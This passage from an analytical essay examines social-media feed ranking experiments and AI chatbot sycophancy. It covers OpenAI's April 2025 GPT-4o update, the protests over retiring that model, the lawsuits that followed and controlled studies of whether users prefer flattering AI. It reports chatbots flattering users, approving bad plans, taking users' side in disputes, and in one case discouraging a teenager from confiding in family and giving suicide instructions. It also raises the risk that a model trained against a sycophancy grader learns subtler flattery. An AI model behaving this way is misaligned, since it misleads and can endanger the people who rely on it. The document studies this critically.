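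A later experiment gives more reason to doubt the case for removing such posts. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) followed 664 desktop users for six weeks and found that hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people above a screening threshold for moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no effect. Users whose toxic posts were hidden also felt lonelier, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds consisted more of posts by peers than by celebrities and institutions. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that much of the hostility came from people the users felt connected to, so hiding it cut them off from what their own circle was arguing about. If they are right, some of the clicking that looks like weakness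 of will is sociability, and the two-selves model would wrongly count it as a loss.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that making a feed less divisive reduces use on some platforms but not on others. The study tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One ranking moved constructive posts up and insulting ones down, and another inserted news from credible outlets. On average, the alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. So X's ranking was not getting the most use out of its desktop users, and the company could have made the feed gentler without reducing the time they spent on it.

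Users reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative rankings overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly with those that added news or showed posts that contradicted political stereotypes. A company would have had a reason to adopt the alternatives based on time spent on X, but a reason to reject them based on satisfaction surveys.

### How much of the filter bubble comes from ranking

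A *filter bubble* forms when personalised ranking hides opposing views from people without their knowing it. The activist Eli Pariser popularised the term in 2011. A filter bubble differs from the separation people create themselves when they choose their friends and the outlets they follow.

In 2020, the median American Facebook user got 50.4% of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, Pages and Groups, and 14.7% from the opposite side. Complete isolation was less common, and Iyer notes that about a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Political news from Pages and Groups was more segregated than news from friends. This suggests that users' choices play a role, because people are more likely to pick Pages and Groups for their content than to pick friends for what they post.

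The academics working with Meta measured the effect of ranking itself by comparing the political news that users could have seen, given their connections, with the news the ranking showed them. Liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less after ranking when the academics counted by website, but ranking made no difference on average when they counted by individual story.

Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, argues in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that separation should be counted by story rather than by website. Suppose equal numbers of liberals and conservatives use a video site but never watch the same videos. They would look perfectly mixed in a count by website, even though a count by story would show that they are completely separate. If the feed then ranked links to that site lower, separation by website would appear to increase even if people's exposure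 to each other's stories had not changed. Messing is not neutral, because he co-wrote an earlier Facebook study that stressed users' own choices, but the academics also warn that counting by website understates how separate the audiences are.

The trial of chronological feeds doesn't fit a simple filter-bubble explanation either. Replacing Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%, but it also reduced the share from sources on the other side from 20.7% to 18.7%. The share from sources in between rose.

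Over time, a feed's ranking becomes difficult to separate from users' own choices, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) observed this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either its ranked feed or its chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some had to change feeds, while others kept the one they already had.

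Participants who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined index of views on policy and current events. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political views, probably because people had followed conservative activists they found through the ranked feed, and those accounts still appeared in the chronological feed. However, the participants who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

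The ranking on X raised the conservative share of political posts for everyone, from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. A filter bubble would have shown Democrats less conservative material. The ranking appeared to change the minds mostly of people who already leaned conservative. Elon Musk had bought the company the year before, but an earlier study of Twitter's ranking under its previous owners also found a tilt to the right, so the tilt may come more from what engages people than from what the owner wants.

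Most of the experiments found little or no effect on *affective polarization*, the extent to which people like their own party's supporters more than the other party's. Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram made no significant difference, and neither did cutting Facebook posts from like-minded sources by about a third in another trial. Switching feeds on X also had no effect. The alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed the gap by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, about as much as it has widened in the United States every two and a half years.

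These small numbers could understate the effect of ranking on a society. Each trial changed the feeds of a few people while everybody else kept writing for the old ranking. If a platform changed its ranking for all its users, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently, and no experiment on individual users can measure that change.

### When users can choose the ranking

Some X users also opt out of engagement ranking when they can. At the start of the 2023 experiment, 24% of the participants were using the chronological feed, although the ranked feed was the default. They were slightly older and better educated than the rest, and more of them used X for serious news. The participants came from a survey panel and all used X at least several times a month, so the share may well differ among occasional users.

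A quarter is a large share of people to turn down a default, which suggests real demand for something other than engagement ranking. But the ranking still made people who had turned it down more likely to keep up their use of X. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those whom Gauthier and colleagues moved to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The two-selves model would predict this for people whose reflective self had chosen the chronological feed. They may also have found that they liked the ranked feed. The experiment found no significant change in their well-being, which gives neither explanation much support.

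The European Union has made a choice of this kind compulsory for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each of their recommender systems, Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires them to offer at least one option that does not rely on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The option does not have to be chronological or the default. A feed of the most popular posts in the country could qualify, and it would show many of the same posts as a feed ranked by engagement.

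A company can also meet an obligation to offer an alternative feed without making it a good one. The company designs both feeds and earns more when people use the ranked one. Low use of a dull alternative is weak evidence about whether people would choose a better one.

Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, lets outsiders write the rankings. A user can pick a feed built by someone else, perhaps one that shows only posts about astronomy or favours friends who seldom post, and can switch feeds without losing her followers. She can also subscribe to services that label posts, such as those that are rude or contain spoilers. For each label, she chooses whether to hide the posts, put a warning on them or leave them alone.

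This arrangement removes most of the switching cost that protects a social network from competition. It also lets people set the rules on reflection, before they begin to scroll on impulse. They may use that chance to find calmer feeds or more partisan ones, and the timelines that Milli et al. built from users' stated wishes give reason to expect some of each. The 24% on X can't tell us how many people take up Bluesky's feeds or the EU's option, because the alternatives and the users are different.

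### From feeds to chatbots

A feed can only rank what other people have written. If nobody has posted a clever defence of a user's exact opinion, the feed can't show her one. A chatbot can write one on the spot, so it can fit its answers to her far more closely.

The material that holds people's attention probably also differs between feeds and chatbots. Hostile posts draw replies because there is somebody to argue with, and because they carry news of a user's own circle. A chatbot conversation involves no other people, and few users would return to a chatbot that insulted them. Engagement there seems more likely to reward warmth and agreement than anger. The feed experiments are therefore better evidence that use is a poor measure of welfare than they are of which answers a chatbot company would supply.

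Chatbots have some advantages over social media feeds. People usually open a chatbot with a question in mind and have to type to keep the conversation going, so impulse plays a smaller role than it does with an endless feed, although long chats with an AI companion may be closer to scrolling. Dissatisfied users can also try a rival without persuading their friends to switch. And where subscriptions fund the service, the company has less to gain from long visits.

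User reactions also affect feeds and AI assistants differently. A feed responds to each person's behaviour, so someone who ignores hostile posts will tend to see fewer of them. Preference training pools many people's reactions and changes the model for everyone, so an assistant can become more flattering even to a user who has never rewarded flattery, because enough other people did.

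## GPT-4o: a flattering update and the users who wanted the old model back

Pooled user ratings helped make ChatGPT more flattering in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Under pressure from users, OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published a detailed explanation. That August, the company replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, and paying customers protested until they got GPT-4o back.

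### How the update became flattering

OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments to a model's training separately, then combines the promising ones. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

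The user feedback came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These were a sensible source because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. The company believes that the changes as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how several harmless-looking changes can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.1 above a flattering one, while some newer signals score the flattering answer 0.4 above the frank one. If the newer signals carry a share *w* of the total weight, the flattering answer's overall advantage is

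0.4w − 0.1(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.1.

With β at 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the earlier formula for preference training gives a model that flatters 27% of the time when w is zero. One change that moves 8% of the weight to the newer signals raises this to 35%. Three such changes raise it to 55%, but an engineer who tested each one alone would still have found the frank answer more common.

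Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

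### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's automated tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. The small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The safety tests mainly checked for harm a malicious user might do. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

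Before the release, some of the OpenAI employees who talk to each new model told the company that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. The measurements favoured the update, and OpenAI released it despite their concerns. It later called this the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, and they describe the A/B test in more detail than OpenAI's post-mortem does. OpenAI tested several versions of the update on users, and the one that staff called HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute this finding to four unnamed employees and don't give the size of the gain. The post-mortem mentions usage patterns only as one of the things that A/B tests track.

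The accounts also differ on how clearly anyone saw the problem in advance. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH had felt off to them. According to the article, the team complained that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three unnamed employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that discussion took place outside the formal review. If the employees are right, though, the company had already identified the problem as sycophancy before the release but had no measure of it.

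By April 2025, one of the main ways OpenAI judged ChatGPT was by the share of users who came back each day or week. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that the company had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, when some researchers still asked why it mattered whether people used the product. A spokesperson defended the measure on the ground that people return to something useful, but people can also return to a product because it flatters them.

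GPT-4o could have become flattering without anyone at OpenAI wanting it to. Engineers wanted to learn from feedback and product managers wanted people to come back, and answers that validated users did well by both standards. The decision to release the update was more deliberate, because OpenAI had a warning from its own staff and gave more weight to the metrics.

### Three and a half days

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Complaints about absurd praise started at once. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimates that the episode lasted about three and a half days and says the main problem was that OpenAI had no measurement showing that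 the model was behaving strangely.

The public mocked a model that the test group had liked, and the reason is unclear. The two groups may have seen different things. Somebody in an A/B test sees only her own conversations, so she may believe ChatGPT when it calls her question brilliant. Once thousands of people post the same compliment online, she learns that it meant nothing. Alternatively, most users may have liked the update in April too, and OpenAI may have heard from the minority who didn't. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to the company's most vocal users.

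OpenAI withdrew the update too soon for anyone to find out which explanation is right. The withdrawal is poor evidence that customers abandon flattering products, since few could have cancelled a subscription over one weekend. It is better evidence that reputation matters, because anyone could demonstrate the fault with a screenshot, and within days the embarrassment outweighed a favourable test result.

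The reversal also left some of the flattery in place. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG, though Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and the company did not want to lose those gains. So hundreds of millions of people kept a somewhat flattering assistant through the spring and early summer. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt, but this changes a model's behaviour less than training does.

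In its first public notice, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate ratings. It also planned to offer several default personalities, arguing that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users.

### August 2025: the old model returns

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers for sycophancy and using the scores as a reward signal. Some users found the new model cold. Within 24 hours, the company restored GPT-4o, following what Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* calls overwhelming requests from paying customers.

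OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. Others felt they had lost a friend. A novelist who has spent months learning how to get good ideas out of one model loses some of that work by switching, whatever the old model's tone. A lonely person may want only the warmth. Neither is necessarily asking for sycophancy, since an assistant can be warm and still tell people when they are wrong, but GPT-4o's admirers could only get its warmth along with its habit of agreeing.

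The protesters had influence out of proportion to their number because they were paying customers, knew exactly what they had lost, and all lost it on the same day. People who would get franker advice from GPT-5 had no comparable reason to write in, because few would ever know that its advice had steered them away from a bad plan. OpenAI could also satisfy the protesters easily. It restored GPT-4o as an option for subscribers and kept GPT-5 as the default, so most users stayed with the less flattering model.

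But the feedback also changed the default. OpenAI announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" through small touches such as "Good question", and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum, preserves the announcement. Its author was about to build GPT-5 into a product and complained that "Great question!" was turning up in answers where it had not appeared before. OpenAI could not use one personality to please both businesses that want predictable output and subscribers who want company.

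Four unnamed employees told the Times that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange", writing that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That same month, Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. If the employees' account is accurate, managers saw the safer personality as a commercial handicap within about ten weeks of its release.

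### What users made of the flattery

Some users disliked the flattery, some defended it, and many had theories about where it came from. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied these views in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. They searched Reddit's main ChatGPT forum using 73 keywords and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, which included the August protest.

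The researchers estimated that 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and related behaviour, and 10% was positive. These figures are too rough to show that opinion was evenly split. The keywords included "letter", "press" and "conversation", which would catch many unrelated posts, and the software scored sentiment by counting emotional words. The counts do show that flattery had both critics and defenders on the forum, but the comments that the researchers read closely are more informative.

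Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery mostly when they already knew the answer. One founder gave it bad business ideas, and it approved them all. Others noticed that it lavishly praised questions they knew were ordinary. Some checked its answers by asking the same question with a different slant or giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. Users' memories were a less reliable check. One user recalled the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as sycophantic, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

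Some users who noticed the flattery learned to skip the compliments, and some stopped consulting ChatGPT on personal matters. About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making it more critical. Other users changed provider, including one who was pleased when Grok called an offensive joke rude. Customers like these could make frankness profitable, but a company can win them only after they notice the problem, which may happen late. One user had built a project on ChatGPT's encouragement and gave it up after learning from others that it encouraged everybody.

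The defenders included people who were isolated or recovering from trauma, and a mental-health practitioner who admired how GPT-4o told people that seeking help had taken courage. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to eliminate sycophancy altogether, because it can serve a therapeutic purpose. The practitioner's example doesn't quite support this conclusion, because seeking help often does take courage, and an assistant that says so is being both kind and accurate. The hard cases are people who feel better because they were told something untrue, and we can't tell from forum posts whether the improvement lasts.

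Many users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people subscribed. Some of them cited a GPT-4o system prompt that told the model to match the user's tone and "vibe". Far fewer blamed preference training, the cause closest to OpenAI's own explanation, and some blamed users themselves for rewarding agreement. The Times reporting seems to partly support the commercial theory. In it, employees describe OpenAI choosing the version people returned to, but not setting out to make the model flattering.

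### The last 0.1%

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and the great majority of use had moved to the newer GPT-5.2. Users protested again, partly because they found the new model cold by comparison (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

Real demand for GPT-4o was higher than the 0.1% figure. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), only paying subscribers could choose a model, so free users who missed GPT-4o were not counted. If OpenAI was measuring against its roughly 900 million weekly users, 0.1% is about 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of its 50 million subscribers. If it was measuring against daily users, the number is lower, and the count also misses people who used GPT-4o once or twice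 a week for a particular purpose.

Even so, 98 out of 100 subscribers could have picked GPT-4o on a given day and did not. The protest gave a very different impression, and the Reddit data help explain why. Noshin and colleagues collected posts and comments from about 54,000 accounts, or roughly one for every 15,000 people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. A group of 900,000 could supply that many accounts many times over and still be barely noticeable in the company's usage statistics. The volume of protest was therefore a bad guide to how many people were upset, though it did indicate how strongly they felt.

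When OpenAI removed GPT-4o for everybody at once in August, it could not yet know how many subscribers would leave over it. By January it had months of data. If all 900,000 people had paid $20 a month and all had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $18 million a month. The actual loss was probably much smaller, since many would have stayed. OpenAI could weigh that loss against the work of maintaining an old model, and it said that retiring GPT-4o would let it concentrate on the models most people use.

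OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite the protests, but it says the protesters' feedback had already directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a reworked personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These changes also reached people who had never used GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o stayed available through the API, which lets other companies build products on OpenAI's models. Another company could therefore keep selling a companion that ran on GPT-4o, though users who moved there would leave behind the history and memories stored in ChatGPT.

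### Lawsuits and the tests that followed

After a weekend of ridicule, OpenAI withdrew the April update. The company took months to learn of harm in private conversations, much of it through journalists and the courts. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died the following month. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and, at the end, gave him instructions for suicide. His parents sued in August, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. His conversations about suicide began before the April update, so withdrawing it could not have removed the danger.

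Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases cannot show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because people already in trouble may turn to it. An earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had the same problem. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but heavy use might have harmed them, or unhappiness might have led them to use it more. Both explanations are awkward for a company that treats heavy use as a sign of success.

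After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These shares are similar in size to the one that justified retiring GPT-4o. A group that small matters little to revenue, but any member could sue or become the subject of a news story. In October 2025, the company updated its default model with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards for such conversations by 65–80%.

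Lawsuits do less to discourage ordinary flattery. A founder whose business failed after ChatGPT praised the plan would struggle to prove that the praise caused the failure, and few people would sue over bad advice about a friend. So legal pressure will probably mostly affect conversations about suicide, delusion and dependence, and leave everyday overpraise to the company's own standards.

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would give more weight to employees' hands-on impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These promises addressed why the company had missed the problem. Experts consulted by Fortune (2025)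 doubted that small fixes would cure sycophancy itself, which they saw as an industry-wide problem requiring deeper changes to how companies train models.

OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5 and published the results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model. The company gave each model a fixed set of messages, chosen to resemble real use and to elicit bad answers, and graded the replies for sycophancy.

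| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests on real conversations, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already tried to correct, not the version it had withdrawn in April.

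The main reason for caution is that OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained that way may learn to avoid what the grader penalizes, such as gushing adjectives, but still take the user's side in subtler ways. The drop in sycophancy in real conversations eases this concern only if it was measured by a different standard. Still, a drop this large suggests that a developer can reduce sycophancy considerably by measuring it and training against it. The protest that same month suggests that users may object when it does.

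Two more recent reports on ChatGPT's default models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, have no section on sycophancy. Both give scores for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, areas where OpenAI faces the threat of lawsuits. OpenAI gets these scores by running long conversations between the model and a simulated user who tries to draw out bad answers, then calculating the share of replies that comply with its policies. On emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 and the previous default scored 0.989, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra did better than Sol in all three areas.

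The August release was also a difficult case for the new rules. Sol's score on self-harm fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, the results from one kind of test were worrying while those from live users were good, but this time the live trial had looked for harmful answers as well as popular ones.

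A good score on emotional reliance would not rule out everyday flattery. ChatGPT could tell a founder that a hopeless plan was brilliant and still score well, as long as it did not encourage emotional reliance.

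## Do people prefer flattering AI? Two sets of experiments compared

OpenAI's April 2025 update changed several things in GPT-4o at once, so its success with test users can't show how much they liked the flattery itself. Researchers can isolate flattery by randomly assigning people to chatbots that differ in little else. Two teams released such experiments in spring 2026 and drew opposite conclusions about the market. A team based mostly at Stanford University concluded that users prefer flattering AI, which leaves companies little reason to change it, while two economists concluded that users don't want more flattery than they already get.

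### Advice about quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. They collected about 3,000 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all 2,000 disputes. Across the two sets, the models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, according to Stanford University (2026).

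The 49% is a gap in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presents it as a relative increase. According to the counts in the team's 2025 preprint, when people asked for advice, the models endorsed what the person had done more than twice as often as humans did, in about 87% of cases compared with 39%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time, and the human rate was zero only because the researchers had picked posts where humans had not sided with the writer.

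The requests for advice are therefore the fairer comparison. Even there, most replies from humans and models took no clear position, and the main figures leave those replies out. But when the researchers also counted implicit approval, nearly every model endorsed users more than humans did.

The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined having written one of four Reddit posts. In one post, a man had told his parents about his wife's pregnancy at Christmas in his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. Forum users blamed him, but GPT-4o replied that he had done nothing wrong and had tried to be considerate. Some participants read GPT-4o's reply, and others read a version rewritten to make the same criticisms as the forum users.

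In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". They told the comparison version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and to believe that the user was in the wrong. They told both versions to be polite and empathic, and not to suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it.

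So the comparison AI condemned participants regardless of the facts. The researchers had looked for disputes in which either side might have a case, so its condemnation must often have been as unwarranted as the other version's approval. The experiment did not include an honest adviser, which would have sided with some participants and against others.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the approving version rated how right they had been at about 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for the others. They were 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. They also rated the answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI 8–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

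Approving replies had larger effects on people's judgment in the imagined disputes, cutting their willingness to make amends by 21–28%. Participants in these experiments also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had read the approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read the critical one.

Every participant heard from an adviser before giving their views, so the experiments can't show whether approval made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests that a neutral adviser would be hard to build.

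The team also fed the participants' conversations, turn by turn, to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both endorsed users about as often as the approving version did, so the approving version resembled what companies were already selling. The condemning version was far harsher than either product.

### Advice about money, work and giving

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied a different kind of advice. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide savings between a safe account and a share fund, or how many dull counting jobs to do for 25 cents each. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

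Each participant used two chatbots over the ten decisions. The baseline version had instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic version had the same instructions plus a one-sentence instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Each ran on GPT-4o for some chats and on the newer GPT-5.2 for others.

The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's initial leaning. The additional sentence increased this to 77%.

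The researchers measured *polarization*, the gap between the average choices of people who began with opposite leanings. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations when participants decided without a chat. After a chat with the baseline version, it was 0.22 smaller, or about a fifth, because both groups had moved towards the middle. After a chat with the more sycophantic version, it was about the same as without a chat.

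The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap, and only 10% predicted a fall as large as the one that occurred.

One conversation suggests how a chatbot can take a user's side and still give her a reason to reconsider. A participant was leaning towards committing to more counting jobs. The baseline chatbot agreed that more jobs would earn more money, then warned that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect. Somebody leaning that way has probably already thought about the pay, so the warning is more likely to be new to her.

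Moving towards the middle isn't always an improvement, but on the tasks with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version seems to have reduced errors by less, but it left people more certain of their choices.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 for usefulness and enjoyment, and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. For a random 1% of participants, one of these choices took effect.

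| | Usefulness | Enjoyment | Wanted the same chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.52 | 3.51 | 65% |
| Effect of more sycophancy | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 points |
| Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.3 points |

The fall of 1.5 points could be due to chance. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the true effect lies between a loss of about 3 points and a gain of about 0.1, so extra flattery added almost no repeat use here. The newer model increased repeat use far more. Participants didn't know which model they were using, unlike the subscribers who had campaigned to get GPT-4o back the previous summer.

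### What the flattering chatbot was up against

The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In both, participants favoured something like an ordinary assistant. The alternative in Cheng's experiments was an assistant that condemned them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, where the preference was slight, it was one that flattered them more.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people and found a result like Cheng's in political conversations. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), participants discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with chatbots instructed either to validate or to question their views. A control group talked about cats and dogs. People enjoyed the agreeable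 chatbots more and chose them over the disagreeable ones.

Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, a mistake that the reputation model for newspapers predicts. A user looking for an impartial assistant may therefore pick a flattering one.

The third experiment separated the effect of a sycophantic chatbot's facts from the effect of its validation. Some versions presented facts, and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme, while validation made the chat enjoyable. In principle, a company could therefore present balanced facts in a validating way and keep most of what users enjoy.

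These comparisons leave open whether people would also reject an AI that was frank but fair. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested such an AI in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one, which they called objective, was told to judge claims on their merits, point out flaws and stay respectful. It was also told to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

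Two hundred people then discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of the four. On a five-point scale, they rated the objective version 0.78 lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They rated the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones similarly. An AI can therefore lose its users' approval without condemning them, so the preference that Cheng and colleagues found is probably more than a dislike of being scolded.

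| Study | Less flattering AI | More flattering AI | Which did users favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Condemns the user | Close to an ordinary assistant | The more flattering |
| Rathje and colleagues | Questions the user's views | Validates the user's views | The more flattering |
| Naveed and Fain | Judges claims on their merits | Ordinary assistant | The more flattering |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary assistant | Agrees and validates | No clear difference |
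| Conlon and Schwardmann | Close to an ordinary assistant | Builds the user's confidence | The less flattering, slightly |

People may have disliked the objective version because it sounded cold or because it disagreed with them. Naveed and Fain can't tell which, because their instructions changed both. One of Cheng's experiments varied the two separately, presenting each verdict in both a neutral style and a style like a close friend's. The verdict significantly affected people's intention to return but the style did not, so a warmer voice alone may not make users accept an unwelcome answer.

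### Subject, incentives and the chance to compare

The subject probably matters too. People have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend, which is partly about what sort of person they are, than in deciding how many counting jobs to do for money. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identity or ego. Their tasks included moral choices, and the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap on those as well, but sharing $3 with a stranger is much less personal than a quarrel with a friend.

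Neither set of experiments tested extra flattery on personal quarrels, where demand for it ought to be strongest. Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels but offered nothing more flattering than an ordinary assistant. Naveed and Fain's policy discussions were closer to personal matters than their economic tasks were, and extra flattery brought no visible gain there. But only about 50 people used each version, so the experiment could have missed a small gain.

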